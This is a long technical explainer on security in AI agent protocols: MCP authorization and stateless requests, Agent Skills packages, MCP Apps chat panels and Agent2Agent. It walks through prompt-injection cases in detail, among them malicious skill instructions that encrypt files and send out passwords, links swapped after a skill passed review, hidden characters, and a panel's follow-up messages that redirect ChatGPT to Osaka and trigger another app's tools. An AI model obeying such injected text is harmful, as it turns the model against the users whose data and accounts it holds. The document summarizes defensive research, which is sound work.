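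Issuer validation, the main addition of July 2026, deals with mix-up attacks. In one such attack, the employee also connects the assistant to an attacker's MCP server, which names the attacker's login service. That service forwards her browser to the company's genuine login page, with the assistant's ID and challenge in the request. She recognizes the page and approves, and the genuine service returns a code to the assistant. Because the assistant started this login with the attacker's service, it sends the code there along with the PKCE verifier, and the attacker can use them to obtain a token from the genuine service. PKCE therefore doesn't prevent the attack, and neither does the `resource` parameter, which the attacker's service can rewrite before forwarding the request.

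To prevent this, the assistant records the name of the expected issuer before it opens the browser. The login response includes an `iss` value naming the service that produced it, and the assistant compares the two character by character. Here the recorded name is the attacker's and the `iss` value is the company's, so the assistant must discard the code.

The specification acknowledges that this defence is incomplete, because login services "should" send `iss` but don't have to. If a service neither sends the value nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the check. The company is then exposed through its own honest login service, and the assistant can't prevent it. The maintainers expect a later revision to make the value mandatory.

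Clients that store credentials from an earlier registration must also record which login service issued those credentials and must not send them to any other. Otherwise an MCP server could change the login service it names and collect credentials meant for the old one. Client IDs based on metadata documents don't have this problem because they contain nothing secret and work with any login service.

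### Checks at the server and beyond it

The assistant can now repeat its first request with a token attached. The file server must check that the token is valid and that the login service issued it for this server. The second check, called the audience check, works with the `resource` parameter to stop token redirect. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that implementers still widely omit both the parameter and the check, although the parameter has been required since June 2025. The omission is easy to miss because everything works normally until somebody presents a token issued for a different server.

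If the file server has to call a separate storage service to fetch the document, it must not forward the employee's token and has to obtain another from the storage service's own login service. MCP's guidance calls forwarding the token "token passthrough". The ban protects the storage service from becoming a confused deputy, since it might otherwise assume that the MCP server had already checked the tokens it forwarded. A thief with a stolen token could then use the MCP server as a relay, and the storage service's logs might record the wrong caller. With separate tokens, the storage service can identify the MCP server and apply limits to it.

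If a later call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server can refuse the call with a 403 reply, and the assistant sends the employee back to the login service with a request for both the old scopes and the new one. This keeps the first grant small, but scopes accumulate over time, and an employee who sees many such requests may stop reading them.

### What the stateless redesign removed

Until July 2026, a client began with a handshake, and a remote server could assign the client a session ID to include in later requests. Operators with several machines had to either route each client to the same machine or give all the machines access to a shared session store. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists both the handshake and the session ID as removed. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a `_meta` field, so any machine can answer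 it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate presents this mainly as a way to run servers behind ordinary load balancers.

Security improved as a side effect of the redesign. Zavodchik and colleagues credit it with ending protocol-level session hijacking, in which an attacker uses a stolen session ID to impersonate its owner. The gain was probably largest for servers that were already violating the specification. The November 2025 revision required a token on every HTTP request, even within a session, so a server that used authorization and checked the token properly did not have to rely on the session ID to identify the caller. Sessions also remain in use for now wherever a client falls back to an older version of the protocol.

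The redesign also limits when servers can send requests to clients. Previously, a server could use an open connection at any time to request the user's input or text from the host's model. Now it can do so only in reply to certain client requests, such as a tool call. For example, if the employee's request matches two board documents, the file server returns a result marked `input_required` with a question. The client asks her which document she wants and resends the original call with her answer. A compromised server can still send a deceptive question, but only in reply to such a request.

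### State that the client carries

A server without sessions still needs a record of its progress when it sends a question to the client. MCP lets the server put that record in a string called `requestState`, which the client is supposed to return unchanged when it retries the request. Any machine can then continue the work, but the client might alter the string before returning it. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker who tampers with such state, or guesses a predictable identifier, could take over another user's workflow. They add that the specification calls for developers to verify the state but doesn't define a standard way to do it.

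The final text answers part of this. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to treat `requestState` as attacker-controlled. If the string affects access or business logic, the server must protect its integrity and reject anything that fails verification. One method is to attach a keyed hash (HMAC):

requestState = s ‖ HMAC(k, s)

Here s is the saved information, k is a key held only by the server's machines, and ‖ means concatenation. A client that changes s cannot compute the matching hash without k.

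The hash doesn't stop someone from copying a valid string and using it again. The specification therefore recommends that s include the authenticated user, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. The server can then reject a copied string if it comes from a different user, arrives after the expiry time or accompanies a different request. The same user can still submit it twice before it expires, so a server that redeems vouchers, for example, has to record which strings it has accepted. Akamai's researchers are right that each developer has to choose the format and write these checks, and that two servers may do this very differently.

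For longer tasks, a server can create a handle, such as the ID of a draft email, and have the model pass it back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol (2026) final release announcement describes the handle's visibility to the model as an advantage, because the model can carry the handle from one tool to another. Backslash Security considers the same visibility a weakness, because a handle in the conversation can leak through prompts, tool output or logs, and anyone who finds it can use it until it expires.

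That criticism holds for servers that accept a handle as proof of identity, a practice the specification forbids. If the server ties each handle to the user named in the verified token, as the guidance recommends, a stranger who finds the handle can't use it. Injected text is harder to deal with, because an instruction hidden in the board document can tell the employee's own assistant to use her handle, and the user and token will be correct.

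Local servers have a similar problem. The new rules advise clients not to start a fresh process for each conversation, so one process may handle several unrelated tasks. If the server stores the last document in a shared variable, text from one conversation can appear in another.

### Headers, bodies and metadata

Remote requests now repeat the method and tool name in HTTP headers, so that a gateway can apply its rules without reading the whole message. An attacker could put `read_document` in the header and `delete_document` in the body. The gateway would approve `read_document`, but the server would run `delete_document`. Zavodchik and colleagues list such mismatches among the new risks.

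The specification requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers and reject the request if they differ. The attack therefore works only against a server that ignores this rule or runs an older protocol version without it. Gateways can't verify that a server makes the comparison, but they can check the declared protocol version. The specification recommends that they reject requests that declare an older version instead of relying on unchecked headers.

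Akamai also warns about leaks, which are harder to prevent with a rule. A server can mark some of a tool's parameters, which the client must then copy into headers. If a developer marks a parameter that holds an API key or a customer's name, every load balancer and logging system on the route can record it. Comparing the header with the body won't catch the leak, because the two match.

A simpler mistake is to trust the `_meta` field. Clients can add their own entries to it, and the protocol does not sign them. Zavodchik and colleagues give the example of an entry marking its sender as authenticated and as a member of the tenant "admin". If a server used that entry to decide whose files to return, an attacker could gain access just by adding it to a request. According to the specification, even the client name in `_meta` is self-reported, and servers should not base security decisions on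 it. A careful developer would take the employee's identity from the verified token and use `_meta` only for tasks such as choosing a protocol version.

Akamai published this analysis on June 25, 2026, about a month before the final release, according to SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026). In SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026), Zavodchik goes further and describes critical boundaries as "entirely dependent" on how developers implement them. That is too strong for mismatched headers and altered state, where the final text requires checks, but it fits long-running jobs better. A client can start a resource-intensive job with one low-effort request and disconnect, leaving the server to finish the work. Akamai recommends that operators set their own limits on how much each caller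 can run.

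## Skill packages that load instructions and code into an agent

Even a local MCP server is a separate program that answers requests in a defined format. A skill is only a folder of files. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the open format, requires just one file, named `SKILL.md`. It opens with a few lines of metadata and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. For the board document, the employee might install this one:

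```markdown
---
name: board-summary
description: Summarizes board papers. Use when the user
  asks for a summary of a board document.
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python3:*)
---
1. Run scripts/extract.py to get the document's text.
2. Follow the layout in references/house-style.md.
3. Leave out the names of individual employees.
```

A skill must have a name and a description. Optional fields cover the licence, the skill's technical requirements and the tools it requests, and authors can add their own entries, such as a version number. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

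Agents load a skill in three stages to save space in the model's input. At startup, an agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the rest of that skill's `SKILL.md`. It opens the skill's other files only as it needs them.

Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the format had more than 70 adopting agent platforms, a million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" but "heavily under-specified". The specification still has no rules for signing a skill or isolating its scripts, and security guidance is part of a roadmap that Anthropic proposed when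 it donated the standard to the foundation.

### From installation to execution

If the employee installs `board-summary` from a public skill hub, she trusts the hub, the skill's author and whoever controls the place where the files are stored. ClawHub, the hub for an agent called OpenClaw, stores skills itself, while Skills.sh keeps an index and fetches the files from GitHub. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) identified 121 skills on two hubs that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories. An attacker could have re-registered the old account names and supplied different files to anyone who then installed those skills. The most popular of the 121 had 2,032 downloads.

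*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the assistant next starts, it puts the skill's name and description into the system prompt. A stranger's text then sits beside the developer's standing instructions before the employee has asked for anything. The model also uses that description to decide when the skill applies, so an author who claims that the skill helps with every document may get it loaded for tasks the employee never meant it for.

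When the model activates a skill, the skill's full instructions enter the conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they stay there for the rest of the session and can influence later, unrelated tasks. Claude Code also extends the skill format to allow shell commands, which it runs and replaces with their output before the model sees the text. The model's resistance to malicious instructions therefore can't prevent these commands from running.

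Finally, the model follows the steps and runs `extract.py`. The employee is trusting code that she probably hasn't read. Unless the host confines it, the code can use any file, credential or network connection available to the agent. If the script downloads more code, she is also trusting whoever controls the download address when the script runs.

### Instructions that the model is supposed to follow

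Skills have no equivalent of MCP's login rules because a skill has no connection, and so no other party to authenticate. If following the skill's instructions requires a company service, the agent uses a credential it already holds. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the employee installed the skill author's instructions herself.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skills, which run locally with the user's privileges, with MCP code, which runs on separately administered servers. That contrast holds only for remote servers, since a local MCP server can have the same access as a skill's script. A more important difference is how the model should treat the text it receives. A skill contains instructions written for the model to obey, while a tool's result is supposed to be data, so an instruction inside the result is suspicious.

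Schmotz and colleagues argue that skill files undermine the usual defences against prompt injection, which try to separate instructions from data. A skill file is all instructions, so the model has to pick out the malicious ones. Stricter designs, which fix the agent's plan from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted, also fit poorly because a skill's purpose is to add steps the user did not spell out.

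Whether a step is harmful can also depend on facts outside the file. One test skill, for editing presentations, tells the agent to back up every changed file to a "central server". This is routine if the company owns the server, but if the skill's author owns it, the instruction lets the author steal every presentation the employee edits.

### A permission field that removes a check

The specification defines the `allowed-tools` field as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run". It labels the field experimental and notes that support varies between agents. According to Claude Code's documentation, the agent can use the listed tools without asking the user while the skill is active. Despite its name, the field does not restrict the agent to those tools, and all others remain callable under the user's normal settings. In the example, `Bash(python3:*)` would let the assistant run Python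 commands without a prompt.

The skill's author therefore chooses which prompts to remove. For skills in a project folder, Claude Code ignores the field until the user accepts a dialog confirming that they trust the folder. The documentation advises reviewing these skills before trusting the folder, because a skill "can grant itself broad tool access".

Restrictions have to come from the user or an administrator. In Claude Code, they can add rules that deny particular tools. They can also turn off the shell commands that run before the model reads a skill, except in skills that Anthropic bundles or an administrator manages. Depending on the mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve certain actions or has a classifier review them. These controls determine only whether a command starts. An approved Python command can still do much more than its name suggests, so limiting what it does requires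 a sandbox.

The format leaves sandboxing to each host. Its `compatibility` field can state that a skill needs internet access, but the specification neither grants nor withholds it. A host can be much stricter than the format requires. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) disabled both web access and code execution when they used Claude Code to inspect suspicious skills for *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. `board-summary` could work without a network, but it could not work under those settings because it has to run a script.

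The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) took on Agent Skills and OpenSandbox, a secure-execution project from Alibaba, on the same day but as separate projects. Someone who reviews a skill once for use in several products therefore can't assume that its script will run under the same limits in each.

### How many public skills are malicious

Published figures range from a quarter of public skills having security problems to about one in a thousand being malicious. They differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

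*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,132 unique skills collected from two hubs in December 2025. The researchers searched for risky patterns with fixed rules and machine-learning filters, then had a language model judge the results. This process flagged 26.1% of the skills. On 200 skills that researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of its flags were correct. Many of the correct flags were not evidence of an attack, because the study also counted careless practices, such as installing a software package without specifying a fixed version. The process also flagged legitimate security tools. The researchers classed 5.2% of skills as high-severity, which they considered strongly suggestive of malice.

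Liu, Chen and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, tried to confirm which skills were malicious by running their code. They began with 98,380 skills from the same two hubs in January 2026 and used pattern matching to narrow these to 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials and watched what it did. Of the 762 that triggered a warning sign, two reviewers judged 157 malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. More than half of the malicious skills came from one attacker who impersonated known brands.

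That figure could be too low or too high. Each run had a 60-second limit, and when the team rechecked 413 unconfirmed candidates, 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in that time. The reviewers identified another 1.9% as missed attacks, a rate that would mean about 78 across all the unconfirmed candidates. But when Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 confirmed skills, they judged only 95 malicious, 34 benign and the other 28 risky or ambiguous. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite the hubs' removal of all 157 as validation, but this is weak evidence because a hub has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malware.

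Holzbauer and colleagues studied a larger collection, 238,180 skills from three hubs and GitHub, and found that scanners rarely agreed. Individual scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills, and at least one flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. The team then had a language model compare a sample of flagged skills with the software projects around them. Only 15 of 2,887 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

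The 0.52% figure is the share of malicious skills in a sample that scanners had already flagged, not among all public skills. The sample also excluded ClawHub, where attackers distributed hundreds of malicious skills in a campaign that came to light in February 2026. An attacker can also write a convincing project around a malicious skill. The result is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but it doesn't show that the remaining skills are safe.

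### Why a good scanner still raises mostly false alarms

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best overall was skill-vetter, a community tool, running on the Qwen3.6 model. It missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of the benign ones. The best scanner in use at a hub missed 4.9% of the malicious skills but blocked 17.8% of the benign ones. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner blocked no benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

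The test collection was 60% malicious, whereas malicious skills on a real hub may be very rare. If skill-vetter's error rates held on a hub where 0.16% of skills were malicious, the share of its warnings that were correct would be:

(0.0016 × 0.93) / (0.0016 × 0.93 + 0.9984 × 0.063) ≈ 0.023

On a hub with 10,000 skills, it would catch about 15 of the 16 malicious ones and block about 629 harmless ones. The real number of false alarms could be lower, because earlier researchers had mistaken some of the benign skills in the test for malicious ones. Still, users who see mostly false warnings are likely to start ignoring them. One scanner that ClawHub runs already recommends against installing 45.8% of its skills.

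Many false alarms arose because a scanner flagged a sensitive action without accounting for its purpose. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending an API key to the service that had issued it, which is how API keys are normally used. Attacks often got through even though the scanner had detected the malicious step, because it rated the step too low to block the skill or because a later review by a language model classified the step as harmless.

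### What agents do with a malicious skill

Counts of malicious skills don't show whether an agent would follow them. Schmotz and colleagues tested this by inserting malicious instructions into 23 otherwise legitimate skills and pairing them with ordinary tasks, for a total of 202 combinations. An agent should never follow some of these instructions, such as a "procedure" in a Python coding skill for encrypting the user's files, sending the passwords to an outside server and deleting the originals. For others, such as backing up a presentation, the right response depended on the company's policy, so the researchers also ran them with a policy in the system prompt that either permitted or forbade the action.

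*SkillSecurer* (2026) reports attack success rates ranging from 7–17% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 57–83% for Google's Gemini models. Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. On most models, more than half of the obviously harmful instructions succeeded at least once in five runs that varied the skill, the task and the instruction's position. An attacker can make similar repeated attempts on a public hub by publishing many versions of the same skill.

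These models are old by now, and newer ones resist injection in web pages much better. That improvement may not carry over to skills, because the browser tests in which Claude Opus 5 did so well place the attack in outside content, where a model can treat any instruction as suspect. *SkillSafetyBench* (Xu, 2026) tested 155 further cases in which the user's own request was harmless, and found that attacks through skills and local files consistently led to unsafe behaviour. The pattern of failures depended on both the model and the program around it.

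### Reviewing a skill before using it

One clear security advantage of skills is that people can read them. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that 88.5% of the skills they studied contained no scripts. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 84.2% of the flaws in the skills they confirmed as malicious were in `SKILL.md`, the file a reviewer would open first. A team can also copy a skill into its own repository, review it and keep using that version until somebody approves another. By contrast, the user of a remote MCP server normally can't see its code, and the operator can change it at any time.

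Proper review takes time and expertise, however. Liu, Wang and colleagues built their hand-labelled set of 200 skills by having two researchers with penetration-testing experience spend 15 to 30 minutes on each skill, and the two still disagreed on 34 of them. An employee who installs a skill to get a better summary of a board paper is unlikely to review it as carefully.

Some skill authors also hide text from reviewers, as the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reports in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). The methods that Liu, Chen and colleagues found include invisible characters and comments that disappear when a web page displays the file. The model receives the raw text, so reviewers have to read it too.

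A pinned copy protects against an author who changes a skill after it becomes popular. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes research by Zenity Labs into attackers who cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although that figure doesn't measure how many people lost anything. The pinned copy also needs protection. Claude Code picks up edits to a skill folder during a session, so any program that can write to the folder can change the agent's instructions.

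Pinning fails when the reviewed file points to something outside the folder. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs a June 2026 demonstration in which a security company published a harmless skill containing a link, waited for it to pass review and then replaced the content behind the link. The skill's files never had to change, so their version history would have shown nothing suspicious. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports what appears to be the same case, in which the company AIR got its skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR claims the skill reached 26,000 agents.

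Real attackers also use skills that download and run outside code. This was the most common flaw in the skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, accounting for 159 of 632 instances. A reviewer can copy the linked material into the skill's folder or reject the skill, and a host can block the download by denying network access.

For `board-summary`, the company could do both and let the script read only the board document. The sandbox would then restrict the script, but the instructions in `SKILL.md` would still reach the model that controls the mail tool.

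## Interactive interfaces shown inside a chat

Interactive chat apps rely on web browsers' well-tested ways of confining untrusted code, whereas how tightly an agent confines a skill's script depends on the host. An MCP server sends the host a small web page, which the host displays as a panel in the conversation. If the employee asks for the board document and the file store holds several, the server can show her a list with previews and let her click on one.

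A text reply would be enough for that choice, but text gets slow with more data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) launch post for these panels gives the example of a database query that returns hundreds of rows. Sorting the rows by revenue or opening row 47 takes a click in a panel but another prompt in a text chat. A server could send the figures as data and let the host draw the table. But then, as the maintainers argued in the Model Context Protocol (2025) proposal, every host's developers would need display code for every specialized kind of data.

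### From two toolkits to one extension

Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef created MCP-UI, a community project for sending interfaces through MCP. In October 2025, OpenAI launched apps inside ChatGPT, along with the Apps SDK, a toolkit for building them on MCP. MCP-UI and the Apps SDK used different conventions, so MCP-UI's *OpenAI Apps SDK Integration* told developers who wanted to support both to serve two versions of the same interface.

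In November 2025, maintainers from OpenAI, Anthropic and MCP-UI proposed a common design called MCP Apps. It became MCP's first official extension in January 2026 and is one of two in the July 2026 release. ChatGPT has supported it since February, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, and OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* now advises developers to start with the shared standard. ChatGPT's older names still work:

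| Purpose | MCP Apps | Older ChatGPT name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link a tool to its panel | `_meta.ui.resourceUri` | `openai/outputTemplate` |
| Call a tool from the panel | `tools/call` | `window.openai.callTool` |
| Send a message into the chat | `ui/message` | `window.openai.sendFollowUpMessage` |

A panel that uses only the shared features can run in both ChatGPT and Claude. Checkout, file uploads and saved panel state are available only in ChatGPT.

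One remaining difference between MCP Apps and ChatGPT could expose data. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), the specification for MCP Apps, describes the `structuredContent` field as data for the panel that the host does not add to the model's context. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) observed that ChatGPT passed this field to the model and removed the plain text that the specification intends for the model. If a developer put salary figures in the field for the panel alone, the model would also receive them.

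### How the host confines a panel

The server declares the panel in advance, in the description of the tool that uses it:

```json
{
  "name": "find_documents",
  "_meta": {
    "ui": {
      "resourceUri": "ui://files/picker",
      "visibility": ["model", "app"]
    }
  }
}
```

The host fetches the HTML from the `ui://` address with a `resources/read` request, which it can make before the tool runs. This lets the host check the page for obviously malicious code and record its hash. MCP-UI had returned pages inside tool results, which made review harder. But a page can still load scripts from an outside domain, and whoever controls that domain can change them after the review.

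The host then displays the page in a sandboxed iframe, which embeds it in another web page and restricts its permissions. The browser's same-origin policy prevents pages from reading each other if their origins (protocol, domain and port) differ. When the host is a web page, it must therefore put the panel inside an outer iframe with a different origin from its own. ChatGPT uses subdomains of `oaiusercontent.com` for this. For Claude, Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* shows how to derive a stable subdomain from a hash of the server's address. Writing the HTML directly into an iframe on the host's own page would save a step, but the panel would then inherit the host page's environment, as a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) explains.

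The outer frame needs a separate origin because the specification lets it run scripts and keep its real origin. If that origin were the host's, a script in the panel could read the chat. Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat platform, had a flaw of this kind, though not in MCP Apps. *CVE-2026-26193 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how someone could edit a chat's history to insert a script, which then ran in an iframe with the same two permissions. The attacker could spread it by sharing a link to the chat.

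The MCP client 5ire had a worse flaw because it displayed untrusted HTML without cleaning it or isolating it from the client's own functions. According to the security company PointGuard AI, an injected script could add a new MCP server and use it to run any command on the user's computer. The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

The specification separates panels from the host more firmly than from each other. It does not require a different origin for each server, and notes that hosts typically use one origin per conversation by default. If a host put two servers' panels on the same origin and let both keep that origin, the browser would not stop them from reading each other's contents.

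### What a content security policy can block

The host also applies a content security policy, which limits where a page may load files from and connect to. The server declares the domains its panel needs, with separate lists for network requests, for scripts and images, and for nested frames. The host must build the policy from these lists and may make it stricter, but it may not allow a domain the server has not declared. If the server declares no domains, the panel cannot connect to any outside server.

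This policy does little against a malicious operator, who can declare their own domain and whose server receives every tool call anyway. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that the host warn the user when a panel needs outside domains. OpenAI's plugin review also compares the declared domains with what the panel does. The policy is more useful when the operator is honest and an attacker has slipped a script into the panel, because the attacker's domain is unlikely to be on the list.

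### Which requests need approval

The panel and the host exchange JSON-RPC messages through `postMessage`, a browser function that lets pages with different origins communicate. After a short handshake, the host sends the panel the tool's arguments and result. The panel can then make requests of its own:

| Request | Effect | What the specification allows or requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `tools/call` | Runs a tool on the panel's own server | Host must refuse tools not marked for panels and may ask the user |
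| `ui/message` | Adds a message to the chat and prompts a reply | Host may ask the user |
| `ui/update-model-context` | Gives the model text for later turns | Host may show the text to the user |
| `ui/open-link` | Opens a web page outside the panel | Host may refuse |

The specification does not require the user's approval for any of these. The host also decides whether to grant a panel's request for the camera, microphone or location.

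Suppose the employee clicks on the November document in the file store's panel. The panel's script sends this message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_document",
    "arguments": {"id": "board-november"}
  }
}
```

1. The outer iframe forwards the message to the host.
2. The host checks that `read_document` belongs to the panel's own server and that its `visibility` setting includes `app`. It can also ask the employee to approve the call.
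3. The host sends the call to the file server with her access token, which the panel never receives.
4. The file server checks the token and returns the document, and the host passes it to the panel.

The message doesn't prove that the employee clicked, because the script could have sent it as soon as the panel opened. The model isn't involved in the call, so it can't refuse the request. A server can also mark a tool as available only to the panel, which hides it from the model. Developers use this for refresh buttons and page controls, but it leaves only the host and the server to check the call.

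### How a panel can influence other apps

Now suppose the panel has a button for emailing a summary to the accountant. The mail tool belongs to another server, so the panel cannot call it and instead uses `ui/message` to ask the assistant to send the email. The message has the role `user`, which the host should preserve. The model may therefore read words written by the file server's operator as the employee's own request.

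The Model Context Protocol documentation presents this kind of delegation as an advantage. For example, an app can ask for a meeting, and the host can arrange it through a service the user has already connected, if the user consents. But this delegation gives a malicious app a direct way to turn the model into a confused deputy.

Wang and colleagues tested this in ChatGPT with two apps they had written, a malicious attractions finder and an honest hotel finder. When the user asked for viewpoints near Tokyo, the malicious app returned a genuine list but also used `sendFollowUpMessage` to send the model a message saying that the user was really going to Osaka. When the user later asked for hotels, the model searched for them in Osaka. In a second version, the message instructed the model to call the hotel app immediately, without any request from the user.

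Both attacks worked on all six ChatGPT models tested in May 2026, although GPT 5.2 Thinking needed a message worded as the user's own correction. The browser's isolation stayed intact in both attacks, and the malicious panel never read or contacted the hotel app. A user who noticed the wrong city would probably blame the hotel app or the model.

The researchers also found two parameters OpenAI had not documented. One gave an app's text the priority of a system message, and the other hid the text from the user. The attacks worked without them, and the researchers found no published third-party app that used them. OpenAI received the report on March 9 and ruled it out of scope because its bounty program treated prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour. Both parameters still worked in May.

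The paper shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rates, so it does not show how reliable the attack is. The test apps never went through OpenAI's review, though Wang and colleagues doubt that review would catch such an app, since it can fetch the harmful text from its own server after approval. Newer models may resist the attack better. GPT 5.5 Thinking ignored malicious instructions in `structuredContent`, although it followed them when they came through `sendFollowUpMessage`.

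MCP Apps lets a panel send text to the model without the user seeing it, though the panel can't claim system priority. The launch post lists the ability to "quietly update the model's context for later" as a panel feature. Hosts may display these updates, but the specification doesn't require them to.

In May, 75 of 888 apps used `sendFollowUpMessage`. Removing it would break some of them, and an app could still put instructions in its tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest labelling each message with the app that sent it, and asking the user before one app's text triggers a call to another app. In the longer term, they would give each app a separate context and have a model check what passes between them. They concede that an attacker could fool that model too, because it has to read the text to check it.

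### Deceptive content in a trusted window

Zavodchik and colleagues at Akamai warn that panels bring stored cross-site scripting to AI assistants. An attacker saves a script as ordinary content, and the script runs when someone else views it. Suppose the supplier's page in the board document contains a script. If the file store's panel inserts the page as HTML instead of plain text, the script runs inside the panel. The iframe keeps the script from taking over the assistant, but the script can still read the document on display or show a fake login form.

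The content security policy would not stop the script from running, because the default policy allows scripts written directly into the page. It would block a direct upload to an undeclared domain, a limit that Akamai doesn't mention. But the script could still use the employee's access to call any of the file server's tools that are open to the panel, or ask the host to open a link with stolen text in the address. Akamai describes how such an attack would work, but does not report one against a real panel. The main defence is for the panel's developer to display outside text as plain text, and OpenAI tells developers in its documentation to treat tool results as untrusted input.

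A malicious server can show a fake login form without injecting anything, because it supplies the panel. The specification acknowledges this risk and says hosts should mark the panel's boundary clearly. Other features make the boundary harder to see. Hosts can share their colours and fonts so that panels match the rest of the chat, and a server can request a panel that has no border or fills the screen. If the employee uses the assistant in a browser, the address bar still shows the assistant's domain. OpenAI's rules for shopping plugins limit one form of this deception. A panel can offer payment methods that the customer has saved with the merchant, but that flow cannot collect new payment details.

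### Whether panel actions get the same checks

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers argue in their release-candidate post that panel actions go through the same audit and consent path as direct tool calls. The claim about auditing is well founded, because every request from the panel to the host is a structured message that the host can log. An investigator could use the log to find out which tool a misleading button had called, but the log wouldn't show what the button said or include requests that the panel sends straight to a declared domain.

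The claim about consent depends on the host, because the specification permits an approval prompt but does not require one. A prompt can protect against a deceptive panel because the host draws it. If the prompt names the actual tool and its arguments, a button labelled "Save" cannot hide a request to delete a file. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether apps ask for permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes. A hotel search changes nothing, so only the "always" setting would be likely to produce a prompt in the Osaka attack.

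A user's click is also weak evidence of consent when she can't see everything she is sending. Wang and colleagues found an undocumented ChatGPT function that lets an app place a quotation above the message box. ChatGPT cuts off a long quotation on screen but sends all of it, so an app can hide an instruction after a harmless opening.

Until May 2026, ChatGPT loaded a tool's arguments into the panel at the start, even for tools that needed approval. It now waits until the user has approved the call. The specification still lets a host send the panel partial arguments while the model is writing them. In another host, a panel could therefore receive confidential text and send it to a declared domain before the user had seen an approval prompt.

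## Agent2Agent and requests between independent agents

An assistant that calls a tool or displays a panel still plans the work itself, whereas A2A lets it hand part of the planning to somebody else's agent. Suppose the accountant's firm runs an agent that receives clients' papers, and the employee asks the assistant to send the board summary to that agent instead of emailing it. The two agents belong to different companies, neither of which controls the other's model, tools or instructions.

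### A task instead of a function call

Unlike a function call, an A2A message can be ordinary prose with files attached, and the receiving agent decides what to do with it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents can cooperate without showing each other their reasoning, plans or tools.

This secrecy helps isolate the two agents. The accountant's agent sees only what the assistant sends, so it can't search the company's file store, and the assistant can't look through the firm's records on other clients. But the company gives up some control. A tool call asks for one described operation, while the accountant's agent, asked to "update the year-end file", might read old accounts, call several tools or pass the work to another agent.

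The assistant also has less information when it picks an agent. In A2A, a "skill" is an ability that an agent advertises, not a folder of instructions. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that these skills consist of names, tags and examples, so a client needs a model or its own routing table to match a task to an agent.

### From the agent card to the result

The accountant's firm publishes an agent card. This shortened one leaves out some required fields:

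```json
{
  "name": "Client Papers Agent",
  "description": "Receives and files papers from clients.",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://agent.accountant.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {"extendedAgentCard": true},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "firmLogin": {"oauth2SecurityScheme": {"flows": {
      "clientCredentials": {
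        "tokenUrl": "https://login.accountant.example/token",
        "scopes": {"papers.submit": "Submit papers"}
      }}}}
  }
}
```

The task then runs as follows:

1. The assistant gets the card from `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the firm's domain, from a catalogue of agents, or from its own configuration.
2. It chooses the first interface on the card that it supports, and obtains a credential for the login that the card describes.
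3. It sends the summary in a `SendMessage` request, with the credential in a header.
4. The accountant's agent checks the credential. It then either replies at once or creates a task with an ID and a state, such as "working".
5. If the agent needs more information, such as which financial year the summary belongs to, it changes the state to "input required" and the assistant answers under the same task ID.
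6. The agent marks the task as completed and returns its output, called an artifact. Here the artifact might be a receipt.

Any of these steps can fail without an attacker. Lane (2026, *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*) built a public directory of agent cards and found that most of those already online were not A2A cards.

A long task may outlast the connection, so the assistant can ask the agent to post updates to a web address. A malicious client could supply an address inside the accountant's network, which is another way to attempt server-side request forgery. The specification recommends that agents reject private addresses. It also requires agents to validate file links in messages, because either agent could send the other a link to an internal machine.

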